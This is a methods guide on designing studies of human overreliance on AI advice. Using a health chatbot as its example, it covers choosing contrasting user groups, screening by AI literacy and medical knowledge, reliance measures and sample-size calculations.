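People who are lonely, distressed or attached to a chatbot might be more willing to follow its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues think attachment could increase reliance for practical tasks as well as emotional ones, but say the link still needs research. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues makes the idea more plausible, since a chatbot's friendliness alone made people more likely to agree with a wrong answer. But the participants were answering quiz questions, so the result may not apply to people who confide in a companion chatbot.

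Most research on attachment to AI does not measure over-reliance on its advice. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness and anxious attachment, and compulsive use with depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Almost all the studies were surveys, 20 sampled university or college students, and 17 came from China. These surveys can show that lonely people use chatbots in ways that worry them, but not that they trust chatbots' advice too much, since a person who talks to a chatbot every night may still ask a pharmacist before changing a dose.

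The review also lists being young and being male as risk factors for compulsive use. This finding is about people who struggle to stop using AI, and it is not evidence that young men believe more of what a chatbot tells them.

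## Choosing the user groups for an overreliance study

A study of overreliance should compare users who differ in ways that could change what a company, employer or regulator does next. Age and gender are easy to recruit for, but they predict little about who accepts wrong answers. It usually matters more what people know about the subject, what they know about AI and what happens if they miss an error. Researchers can choose groups on that basis in seven steps:

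1. State the decision that the study must inform.
2. List everyone who uses the system, including people its designers did not have in mind.
3. For each kind of user, rate how often they meet errors, how well they can detect them and how much harm follows if they don't.
4. Turn the differences that matter into two or three measurable characteristics.
5. Choose groups that contrast on those characteristics.
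6. Write the screening questions and cut-offs before recruiting anyone.
7. Check that the people recruited match the intended groups.

### Microsoft's procedure for identifying risk

The early steps overlap with Microsoft's procedure for its product teams. A team answers questions about three risk factors and gathers evidence on how serious each one is.

| Risk factor | Questions for the team | Sources of evidence |
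|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes | What kinds occur, how often, and how hard are they to spot? | Systematic measurement, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, user feedback |
| Impact of overreliance | What goes wrong when users accept a mistake, and how does this vary with the task and the stakes? | Impact assessment |
| User characteristics | How do the risk and the impact differ across user groups? | Existing research, user surveys |

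The team then writes down the level of risk. To help judge that level, it imagines the news headline that would follow if users over-relied on the product.

Microsoft's worked example is an unnamed "product X" that generates documents for businesses. The documents may leave out information, which could lead people to make costly decisions. The example includes an imagined headline, "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data." The team therefore rates the risk as high, and higher still because the users have low AI literacy and, being new to their jobs, low task familiarity.

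The example starts from a particular mistake and harm, which makes it easier to see which users matter. A new employee may not know what a complete sales report contains, and so may not notice a missing section. But the example combines low AI literacy and low task familiarity in one group of users. If those users overlooked the gaps, the company would not know whether to teach them about AI or about their jobs.

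The procedure also covers only products that draw on a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results. Users of those products have something to check an answer against, which users of a chatbot that answers from its training alone may lack.

### The decision and the people affected

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers the public's questions about health. It can afford one safeguard, either a short lesson at sign-up about how chatbots go wrong or a panel beside each answer showing the relevant passage from an official medicine leaflet. The lesson makes sense if people accept wrong answers because they do not expect any, while the panel makes sense if they expect errors but cannot recognise them. The study has to establish which explanation is closer to the truth.

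Deciding whether the public should use medical chatbots at all would require a different study. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them either a language model or a source of their own choice. They concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement, although the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. The study compares tools rather than users, so it would not help the company choose between the lesson and the panel.

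The company also needs to know who will use the chatbot. According to figures cited in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025), 17% of American adults consult health chatbots each month, as do 25% of those aged 18 to 29. The numbers have probably grown since. The intended users are adults with questions about their own health, but parents will ask about their children and carers about elderly relatives. Teenagers will sign up with a false date of birth, and nurses will look up doses during a shift because it is faster than finding the reference book. Support requests and a short survey of early users would identify some of these people before the study begins.

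### Exposure, detection and harm

The ratings in this table are illustrative. In practice, two or more people should rate each kind of user separately, then discuss any ratings that differ.

| User | Exposure to wrong answers | Ability to detect them | Harm if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with an occasional question | Low | Low | Medium |
| Person managing a long-term illness | High | Medium | High |
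| Parent asking about a child's medicine | Medium | Low | High |
| Teenager asking in secret | Medium | Low | High |
| Nurse looking up a fact at work | High | High | High |

Users' exposure to errors depends on how often they use the chatbot and how often it is wrong about the things they ask. Someone with a rare disease may see more errors than someone with a cold. Whether users detect those errors depends largely on their medical knowledge. *What's the Difference?* explains that laypeople have no training in interpreting symptoms or weighing possible diagnoses against each other, so they have little independent basis for checking an AI's recommendations.

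The nurse belongs in the study even though she will catch most errors, because someone who uses the chatbot often can still accept more wrong answers than someone who rarely does. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, an adult who asks five questions a year and misses 60% of the errors accepts an average of 0.3 wrong answers a year. A nurse who asks 200 and misses only 20% of the errors accepts four, and her mistakes reach patients.

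Microsoft notes that users encounter more mistakes when a system makes them often, but that rare mistakes may be harder to detect. A chatbot that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy could therefore expose its users to fewer mistakes but also make them less vigilant, so a team should repeat the ratings after a major update.

### Two characteristics and four groups

Most of the differences in detection come from medical knowledge and from whether people expect the chatbot to make mistakes, which is part of AI literacy. The lesson and the panel address these same differences. Trust matters too, and the researchers should measure it before participants see any answers. But using trust to form groups as well would increase the number of groups to fill from four to eight, since each characteristic has two levels.

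With two characteristics there are four groups:

| | Low medical knowledge | High medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Low AI literacy** | A shop worker who assumes the chatbot looks everything up | A nurse who has rarely used a chatbot |
| **High AI literacy** | A programmer who builds products with language models | A pharmacist who tests AI tools for a hospital |

The shop worker and the pharmacist differ in both characteristics, so the researchers should include a group for each combination of the two, as this table does. The next table gives three sets of invented results for how often each group accepts a wrong answer.

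| Group | If only medical knowledge matters | If only AI literacy matters | If people need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy, low medical knowledge | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| High AI literacy, low medical knowledge | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Low AI literacy, high medical knowledge | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| High AI literacy, high medical knowledge | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A study that compared only the shop workers with the pharmacists would find 60% against 30% in every case. It could report that "less expert users" over-rely twice as much, but the company still wouldn't know which safeguard to buy. The company should choose the panel if only medical knowledge matters, and the lesson if only AI literacy matters. If people need both, the lesson alone would do nothing for most of the public, who might have to see the panel as well. The simple model of checking predicts something like this last pattern.

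Adding the scores for the two characteristics together has the same drawback. A programmer with full marks on AI and none on medicine would get the same total as a nurse with the opposite scores, although they might accept different errors.

A measure of expertise can easily end up measuring AI use as well, as it did in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). The study observed 20 professionals at a technology company doing a data analysis task with an AI agent. It measured data science expertise with 28 self-rated items, some of which asked how often people did such work with AI, so frequent AI use raised a participant's expertise score. This may be one reason why expertise and trust in AI correlated at 0.51 in the sample.

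When characteristics are related, some groups can also end up almost empty. Ma and colleagues grouped participants by expertise and trust, and had seven trusting experts, seven trusting novices, five sceptical novices and only one sceptical expert, too few to learn much about that group. The chatbot study could have the same problem if people with medical training also tend to know more about AI. The solution is to set a quota for each group and keep recruiting until all four are full, even if it takes two months to find the nurses who rarely use chatbots.

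*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared language models simulating users with published results from people, and found that the simulations it tested could not replace human measurements. One simulation relied on answers an average of 13.3 percentage points more often when the question had a label that matched the question's subject.

### Groups to leave out

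Researchers need a reason for each user group they leave out. In the chatbot study, some reasons are ethical and others concern what the comparison could show.

**Teenagers** are at enough risk to deserve their own study. They need parental consent and different screening questions, and a handful of them spread across four groups would reveal little.

Researchers should not give deliberately wrong health advice to people who are in distress or having a medical emergency. Even when the participants are healthy adults, researchers must tell them the correct answers before they leave.

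**People who use the chatbot in a second language** may miss errors because they have trouble with the wording rather than because they lack medical knowledge. Including them without a separate quota would make the effect of medical knowledge harder to see.

**Community health workers** know more than most patients and less than most nurses, so they fit neither side of the contrast, but they are still worth studying. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with ASHAs, community health workers in India, and the more experienced and educated ones seemed less likely to follow incorrect advice. If the company planned to sell its chatbot to health programmes, community health workers would become the top priority.

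The study includes older adults. The evidence that age itself changes overreliance is weak, so the researchers can record each participant's age and recruit a similar range of ages for each group.

### Screening questions

Ready-made questionnaires exist for both characteristics, but many ask people to rate themselves. *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of attitudes to health chatbots, rightly measured AI literacy and eHealth literacy separately. For AI literacy, participants rated how good they were at tasks such as "Recognizing whether I am dealing with an application that uses AI". For eHealth literacy, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I know which health information can be found on the internet".

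Self-ratings partly measure confidence, as the research on AI literacy scales shows. In addition, knowing where to find health information is different from knowing any medicine. A person could agree with every eHealth statement and still not recognise a dangerous dose. The chatbot study therefore needs questions with right answers. These are invented examples:

| Characteristic | Question | Correct answer |
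|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | A chatbot names a medical study to support its answer. What does this prove? | Nothing, until someone finds the study and reads it |
| AI literacy | You ask a chatbot the same question twice and get different answers. How can this happen? | It generates each answer afresh, with some randomness |
| AI literacy | A chatbot says it is certain about a dose. What does this tell you? | Very little, because chatbots can state errors confidently |
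| Medical knowledge | Why can it be dangerous to take paracetamol tablets with a cold and flu remedy? | Many of these remedies already contain paracetamol |
| Medical knowledge | Why should someone on warfarin ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen? | The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding |
| Medical knowledge | What can a sudden, extremely severe headache be a sign of? | Bleeding in the brain |

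Each question would have four options, plus "I don't know" to discourage guessing. The medical questions should cover the same areas as the chatbot's answers without repeating facts from them, or participants would learn what to look for. Asking whether chatbots invent studies also warns people that they might. Screening people a week or two before the main study, among unrelated questions, should weaken the effect.

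Testing what people know is a better way to choose user groups than asking what they would do. Ma and colleagues found that professionals' stated willingness to delegate to AI was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task. Asking how familiar people feel with a topic is also a poor way to screen them, because greater familiarity was associated with accepting more wrong answers in the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

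### Cut-offs

Suppose each test has eight questions. The researchers might count 0 to 3 correct answers as low and 6 to 8 as high, after a small pilot to confirm that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. Someone guessing at random among four options would get six or more right about 0.4% of the time, so the high group should contain few lucky guessers.

Researchers must set the cut-offs before recruitment because moving them afterwards can change the groups substantially. Ma and colleagues divided their participants at the widest gap in the scores for each characteristic, which they could find only once they had the data. They describe the groups as a way to organise their observations rather than as natural types. Dividing people at the average score instead would have moved six of the 20 to different groups, giving three trusting novices rather than seven and three sceptical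 experts rather than one. A researcher who tried several cut-offs and reported the one with the clearest result could mistake chance for a real difference between groups.

### Checking who turned up

Job titles are a rough guide to knowledge. Ma and colleagues recruited five people from each of four occupations. All five data scientists scored as experts, but so did two product managers and one software engineer. Grouping participants by job title would have classed three of the eight experts as novices.

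People may also misstate their qualifications to get paid work. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments with doctors recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. On a diagnosis task where guessing would give 25% correct answers, the doctors averaged 74% without AI. The researchers discarded data from anyone whose first answers were close to 25% correct, in case they had lied about being doctors.

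Screening participants by their results on the main task catches people who know no medicine, but a biology graduate with some general knowledge could pass. It could also remove a real doctor who did badly, which would make the remaining doctors look more skilled than doctors generally are. Testing medical knowledge with separate questions avoids using the main task's results to decide who belongs in the study.

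In the chatbot study, participants could answer four new questions on each subject at the start of the session, before they see any AI output. Some scores will regress towards the mean, so one weaker result does not prove that someone is in the wrong group. Combining the earlier and new answers gives a more accurate measure of what each participant knows. The researchers should decide in advance which combined scores would lead them to move or remove a participant, and report how many participants this affected.

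### A representative sample or more high-risk users

With a representative sample, the company can estimate how often its users as a whole accept wrong answers. The sample will also include people nobody thought to worry about, which helps protect the study against a mistaken theory about who is at risk. But it has to represent users rather than adults in general. If 17% of adults consult health chatbots each month, a representative sample of 1,000 adults would contain about 170 users, who would be younger on average than the other adults.

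A representative sample can include too few people from a small group to compare it with others. If nurses and others with high medical knowledge but low AI literacy are 5% of users, a sample of 200 would include about 10 of them. Recruiting extra people from the groups that matter most makes the comparison possible, and it suits a company that needs to know where its safeguards fail.

Extra recruitment distorts the overall figure unless the researchers correct for it. In the invented results where only medical knowledge matters, suppose that 85% of users have little of it. The true overall rate of accepting wrong answers is then 55.5%, but four equal groups would average 45%. Weighting each group by its share of real users corrects this if the company knows those shares. A short screening survey of a few thousand early chatbot users could supply them, and the researchers could then recruit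 equal groups for the experiment.

### Professionals, crowdworkers and students

Most studies recruit people who are easy to find. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' knowledge. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites another survey, which found that most experiments used decisions from areas such as medicine, finance and criminal justice, but that experts rarely took part.

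Researchers have good reasons to recruit crowdworkers, who are cheap and available in large numbers. The reviewed studies had about 309 participants on average, whereas studies of professionals are often too small to answer their research question. *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students who diagnosed forearm fractures in children using two versions of an AI system. The abstract suggests that only the students tended to over-rely on the less automated version. But the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure, including accuracy when the system was wrong (p = 0.21), and the paper describes the study as underpowered. The researchers also grouped participants by professional status, although a physician may know little about children's fractures.

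Whether laypeople can stand in for professionals depends on the training and experience the professionals would bring to the task. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public in their aircraft experiment by arguing that relatively junior military personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. They add that experts' previous training could bias comparisons between countries. The argument is reasonable for new recruits but weaker for operators with months of practice, since the participants had only five practice rounds, and in the medical experiments people trained for the specific task accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

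User groups can differ in motivation as well as knowledge. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked members of the public to judge the accuracy of information an AI had extracted from science articles. It notes that professional data curators care more about the quality of a dataset and know how their source texts are organised, so they might accept fewer of the AI's explanations. It also notes that students and volunteers do some of the curation in genomics. Studies for those projects can recruit novices, since they are the actual users.

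In the chatbot study, laypeople are the intended users, so the two groups with low medical knowledge can come from the public. The other two groups need practising nurses, pharmacists or doctors. Medical students would be easier to recruit, but they are mostly young, have less experience with patients and may know more about AI than older clinicians do. A difference between them and the public could come from any of these traits.

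Online platforms are also a bad place to recruit people with low AI literacy. In research by Tully and colleagues, an online sample scored well above a representative sample on the same AI literacy test. Recruiting through clinics, libraries and telephone panels would be slower but reach more of the people the company is worried about.

### Fixed groups or a continuous score

Fixed groups are easy to explain to the people who will act on the results, and they guarantee enough participants at both ends of the scale. But they also discard information, because someone with three correct answers and someone with none both count as low, even though they may behave quite differently.

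A split can even hide a real pattern. In the aircraft experiment, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% to 25% and then fell to 16% as people's AI background increased. If people were spread evenly along the scale and Horowitz and Kahn had split them at the peak, the two halves would have averaged about 23% and 22%. The obvious conclusion would have been that AI background makes no difference. (As before, these figures combine right and wrong advice.)

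The chatbot study can use quotas to recruit people from all four combinations, then use each person's actual number of correct answers in the analysis. But recruiting only low and high scorers would leave no data on people in the middle. Adding a smaller quota of people with four or five correct answers on the AI test would let the study test whether people with a little knowledge do worse than both low and high scorers.

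### Whether long series of tasks provoke overreliance

The choice of groups will not matter much if the experiment makes everyone careless. Participants in studies of AI advice often make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which few people do with a chatbot at home. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether this inflates the overreliance that studies measure.

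In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI model's prediction shown above each biography. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the AI was wrong about one in every block. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while the others did the blocks over ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Some participants in each group also saw explanations of the predictions.

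Overreliance rose as the series went on. By the fitted line, people who did everything in one sitting accepted about 47% of wrong predictions in the first block and about 60% in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. They may have got bored and stopped checking, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they may instead have come to trust the AI, which could also happen outside a laboratory.

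The short sessions should have distinguished between these possible causes but did not. Overreliance was no lower among people who had short sessions. One analysis found it about 11 points higher, while another found no significant difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so ten short ones may have been as tiresome as one long one. Overreliance rose over time in every group except people with short sessions and no explanations, but with about a dozen people in each condition, this exception could be due to chance.

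The cause is therefore still unclear, but a 13-point rise is large enough to affect a comparison between groups. If crowdworkers paid by the task tire sooner than nurses who are curious about the chatbot, a long series of questions could produce a difference unrelated to medical knowledge. Researchers can limit this by shuffling the question order for each participant, spreading the wrong answers evenly, and checking whether the groups already differ on the first few questions.

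A shorter series gives each participant fewer chances to see a wrong answer. At a realistic error rate of 10%, a participant who asks 12 questions would see about one. Making the chatbot wrong four times out of 12 gives more data, but some participants will notice and become more suspicious than they would be at home. Four in 12 is probably still better for the company's purpose, because the groups can be compared despite some extra suspicion as long as it affects them all similarly. However, the resulting rates would not be good estimates of how often people accept wrong answers at home.

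### The FDA's rule for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked makers of medical devices to test them with each distinct group of users. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) treats groups as distinct if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device, or if they would use it for different tasks. Health professionals and laypeople always count as separate groups if both will use the device, and so do children and adults. The FDA acknowledges that users differ in unlimited ways and tells manufacturers to concentrate on differences that could affect how users interact with the device, such as education, literacy, impairments and occupation.

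By that standard, the chatbot would need separate tests with patients and nurses. AI literacy could justify dividing users further, because the guidance also separates users whose knowledge or experience gives them a different potential for error. Diabetes can damage sight, so the guidance suggests including users with diabetes who have impaired vision. The same could apply to the chatbot, since some of its users may be unable to read a panel of small print beside the answer.

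Other parts of the guidance would improve most overreliance studies:

- A company's own employees should not serve as participants, except in rare cases where they are the only users.
- Participants should get the same training as real users, and none if real users would get none. Some time should pass between the training and the test.
- Participants should not have to think aloud, because people do not normally use a device that way.

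Ma and colleagues asked the 20 professionals in their study to think aloud. Explaining each step to a researcher might make people check more than they would alone, which is a reason for caution about the study.

The FDA's human factors guidance for medical devices recommends, but does not legally require, at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, and some kinds of device may need more. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that its core expectations are unchanged, including testing with each distinct population. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists the revisions as new definitions, a rewritten documentation section and a deleted appendix. None of these concerns the number of participants, so the minimum of 15 appears to stand.

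The number comes from research on finding interface problems. The FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people used the same software. Faulkner repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems the people in each sample had run into.

| People in the sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
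| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Going from five people to 15 makes a bad sample much less likely, while going from 15 to 30 adds little. But these figures are for one piece of software, and the guidance says that subtle problems take more people to find. It also says the test is meant to discover why errors happen, not to measure how often.

Testing the chatbot with 15 nurses and 15 patients might well show that people overlook the leaflet panel or mistake it for an advertisement, but it would be less likely to reveal a rare lapse. If 5% of users would accept a particular wrong dose, there is only a 54% chance that a group of 15 would include at least one of them. If no one in the group accepted it, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%. Fifteen people per group is a sensible size for a first round of testing, before the company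 pays for the much larger groups it needs to compare rates of overreliance.

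## Sample sizes and fair comparison between groups

Two groups of users can accept very different shares of wrong AI answers even though the AI influences both equally, or the same share even though one group is much easier to sway. Researchers therefore need to know how each group would have done without AI. They also need enough participants to tell a real difference between groups from chance. Fifteen people per group, the FDA's minimum for finding design problems, is far too few for that.

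### What people would have answered without AI

In this example with invented numbers, a task has two possible answers and the AI's advice is always wrong. Working alone, novices are right 50% of the time and experts 80%. Both groups switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20% of cases. The last row of the table adds a group of experts who are easier to persuade.

| Group | Right without AI | Right answers given up | Agreement with wrong advice | Errors added by the AI |
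|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 20% | 60% | 10 points |
| Experts | 80% | 20% | 36% | 16 points |
| Easily persuaded experts | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40 points |

Agreement with wrong advice includes both the mistakes people would have made alone and the right answers they give up. It is 60% for the novices (50% plus 10%) and 36% for the first group of experts (20% plus 16%). Agreement alone would suggest that the AI misleads novices more easily, although both groups give up 20% of their right answers.

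Each figure suits a different decision. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses its staff will make when the AI is wrong needs the agreement figure, whatever the cause of the errors. The share of right answers given up measures how strongly the AI sways people who knew better, so it suits comparisons of how easily groups are influenced. To decide whether to use the AI at all, the hospital needs to know how many errors the AI adds, but it would also have to count the errors that good advice prevents.

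If participants see the AI's answer straight away and nobody works alone, researchers can measure only how often participants agree with the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue for asking people to answer first, because otherwise nobody can tell how they would have decided on their own. Most studies now do this, including 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. But few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so may change how they treat its advice.

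A control group without AI avoids that problem. In one of the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with a control group. But this comparison gives only an average effect, so it cannot show which individuals the AI swayed. Each user group also needs its own control group, because researchers cannot infer how experts would have done without AI from how novices did.

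When *Beyond AI advice* estimates acceptance from control groups, it sets the rate for a question to zero if people who saw the advice moved away from it. Some of those movements will be due to chance, and replacing them with zero stops them from cancelling out chance movements toward the advice.

### Willingness to accept advice and ability to judge it

Schemmer and colleagues propose a two-part measure for studies that record a first answer:

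relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

A perfect user would score 100% on both. The measure leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

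Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also be used in the signal detection formulas applied earlier to AI literacy lessons. Relative AI reliance is the hit rate, and 100% minus relative self-reliance is the false alarm rate. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) then describe only what people do once they disagree with the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI misjudged half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

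| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Bias (c) | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Without explanations, participants could barely tell good advice from bad and were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. They kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as good judgement, but they also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right.

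The explanations may not have improved their judgement either. Acceptance of right advice rose by 9 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 2. That difference of about 7 points has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could easily be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested such a difference directly and found that the effect of explanations on accepting right advice was not significantly different from their effect on accepting wrong advice.

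Signal detection can mislead if it includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose the novices and experts in the first example also correct 20% of their wrong answers when the advice is right. Neither group can then tell good advice from bad. Across all cases, however, the experts end up agreeing with 84% of right advice and 36% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.35, while the novices agree with 60% of each, which gives a d′ of zero. The experts' score comes entirely from knowing the subject, and both groups score zero if the calculation covers only disagreements.

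*Beyond AI advice* counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, in ten sets of data covering 1,229 people and over 41,000 decisions. On average, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong but were very reluctant to take advice.

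For the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without AI, the researchers also sorted participants into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The best third remained more accurate than the others when using AI, but high and low performers did not differ systematically in sensitivity or bias. This adds to the doubt about whether experts are better at catching the AI's errors or just better at the task.

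Counting only disagreements leaves few chances to see whether people who are usually right accept correct advice. Someone who is right 80% of the time and receives correct advice on eight questions has a 17% chance of having been right on all eight already, which leaves them with no score for relative AI reliance. Scores can also depend on how difficult the questions are. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), high-ability participants scored better on both parts of the measure when the cases were more complex. Groups should therefore see the same questions, and researchers should check whether the groups disagreed with the AI on similar ones.

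Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the amount of reliance from its quality in another way. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right. For example, suppose someone disagrees with the AI on ten questions, and the AI is right on six of them. The person might follow the AI on six questions, which is the right number, but three of those might be questions the AI got wrong. Telling this person to rely on AI less would not solve the problem, because they also rejected three of its correct answers.

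Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions and found that people had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. If Guo and colleagues are right, people needed help identifying which answers to doubt more than they needed a general warning.

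### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another would accept a particular wrong answer. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

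Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. For rates of 40% and 30%, each group needs about 356 people if each person sees one wrong answer.

| Rates to compare | People per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 82 |
| 40% and 30% | 356 |
| 40% and 35% | 1,471 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many participants. With 15 people per group, a study would detect the difference between 40% and 30% less than one time in ten. A study with 309 participants, the average in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, would still miss it more than half the time if it split them into two equal groups and showed each person one wrong answer. "No significant difference" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that two groups are alike.

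Researchers sometimes plan their sample size around a "medium" effect instead of choosing the difference they want to detect. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) did this and arrived at samples of 187 to 286 people, depending on the analysis. A medium difference between two groups usually means half a standard deviation, which takes about 63 people per group to detect, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. If one group accepts 40% of the AI's errors and another accepts 30%, the gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the second group accepts a quarter fewer errors, which a hospital would probably care about. The smallest difference that would change someone's decision is therefore a better basis for the sample size.

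### Several answers from each person

Showing each participant several wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it might seem. Someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next, so the second adds less information than an answer from a new person would. If each person sees k wrong answers, and r is the correlation between one person's responses, the sample becomes:

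people per group = 356 × [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

| Wrong answers per person | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 | 356 |
| 4 | 89 | 143 | 223 |
| 12 | 30 | 95 | 193 |

The health chatbot study described earlier would show each person four wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.2, it would need 143 people per group to detect the difference between 40% and 30%. Showing 12 wrong answers instead would reduce each group by about 48 people, but participants would have more chances to get tired or suspicious.

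Researchers who treat every response as independent will too often find differences between groups that don't exist. If each person sees 12 wrong AI answers and the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 27%. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people vary and allows for it.

Questions vary, as people do. If a study uses only four wrong answers and one concerns a drug that every nurse knows, that question could account for much of the difference between nurses and the public. Using more questions would reduce this problem in a way that recruiting more people would not. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), on people's ratings of computer-written text, recommends simulating both kinds of variation before an experiment.

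A sample large enough to compare different AI responses may be useless for comparing users. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) chose its sample size for the first purpose. Its researchers ran a pilot with 57 people, used a mixed-effects model of the results to simulate studies of 100 to 500 people, and found that 300 gave more than 80% power. Of the 304 people in the final sample, 97.5% had at least basic experience with language models, and only about eight did not.

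### Testing whether a safeguard helps one group more

Testing whether a safeguard's effect differs between groups takes many more people than comparing the groups themselves. Suppose a lesson cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30% among people with low AI literacy but has no effect on people with high AI literacy, who stay at 30%. The study has four cells, because some people in each group take the lesson and others don't. If each person sees one wrong answer, the study needs about 680 people per cell, or more than 2,700 in total, to show that the lesson's effect differs between the groups. If each person sees four wrong answers and the same person's responses have a correlation of 0.2, the total falls to about 1,100.

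The number is so large because the researchers are estimating a difference between two differences, and all four rates are uncertain. *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention*, a paper on treating back pain, gives the rough rule that a trial just large enough to detect a treatment's overall effect can detect a difference between subgroups only if that difference is about twice the overall effect. The example fits this rule, since the lesson's average effect is 5 points and the difference between the groups is 10.

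Testing the lesson separately in each group often makes it appear to work in one group and not the other when its effect is the same in both. If the lesson cuts acceptance from 40% to 30% in both groups, and each cell has 356 people, each separate test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, so there is a 32% chance that only one test will be significant. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, tells researchers to test whether the effects differ from each other. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports analysed subgroups, but only 42% of those used such a test.

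Researchers should also decide beforehand what counts as an equal effect. A lesson that cuts acceptance of wrong AI advice from 40% to 30% in one group and from 20% to 15% in another removes a quarter of the errors in both, but twice as many percentage points in the first.

### Split scores and long lists of characteristics

Splitting people at the median score on an AI literacy test discards information, which makes a real difference harder to detect. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on health research, gives an example in which a median split reduces power as much as discarding 36% of the data. With that loss, a study of 356 people would have about as much power as a study of 228 that used the full range of scores. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* adds that the loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the average. Recruiting only low and high scorers,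 as the chatbot study mostly does, avoids some of this loss because few people score near the cut-off.

Testing many characteristics makes false positives more likely. In simulations for *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine*, researchers tested three characteristics that had no effect, and at least one appeared significant about 14% of the time. With ten independent tests, the figure would be about 40%. A researcher who records age, gender, education, trust, personality and five other traits will therefore often find that at least one appears to predict overreliance, even if none does.

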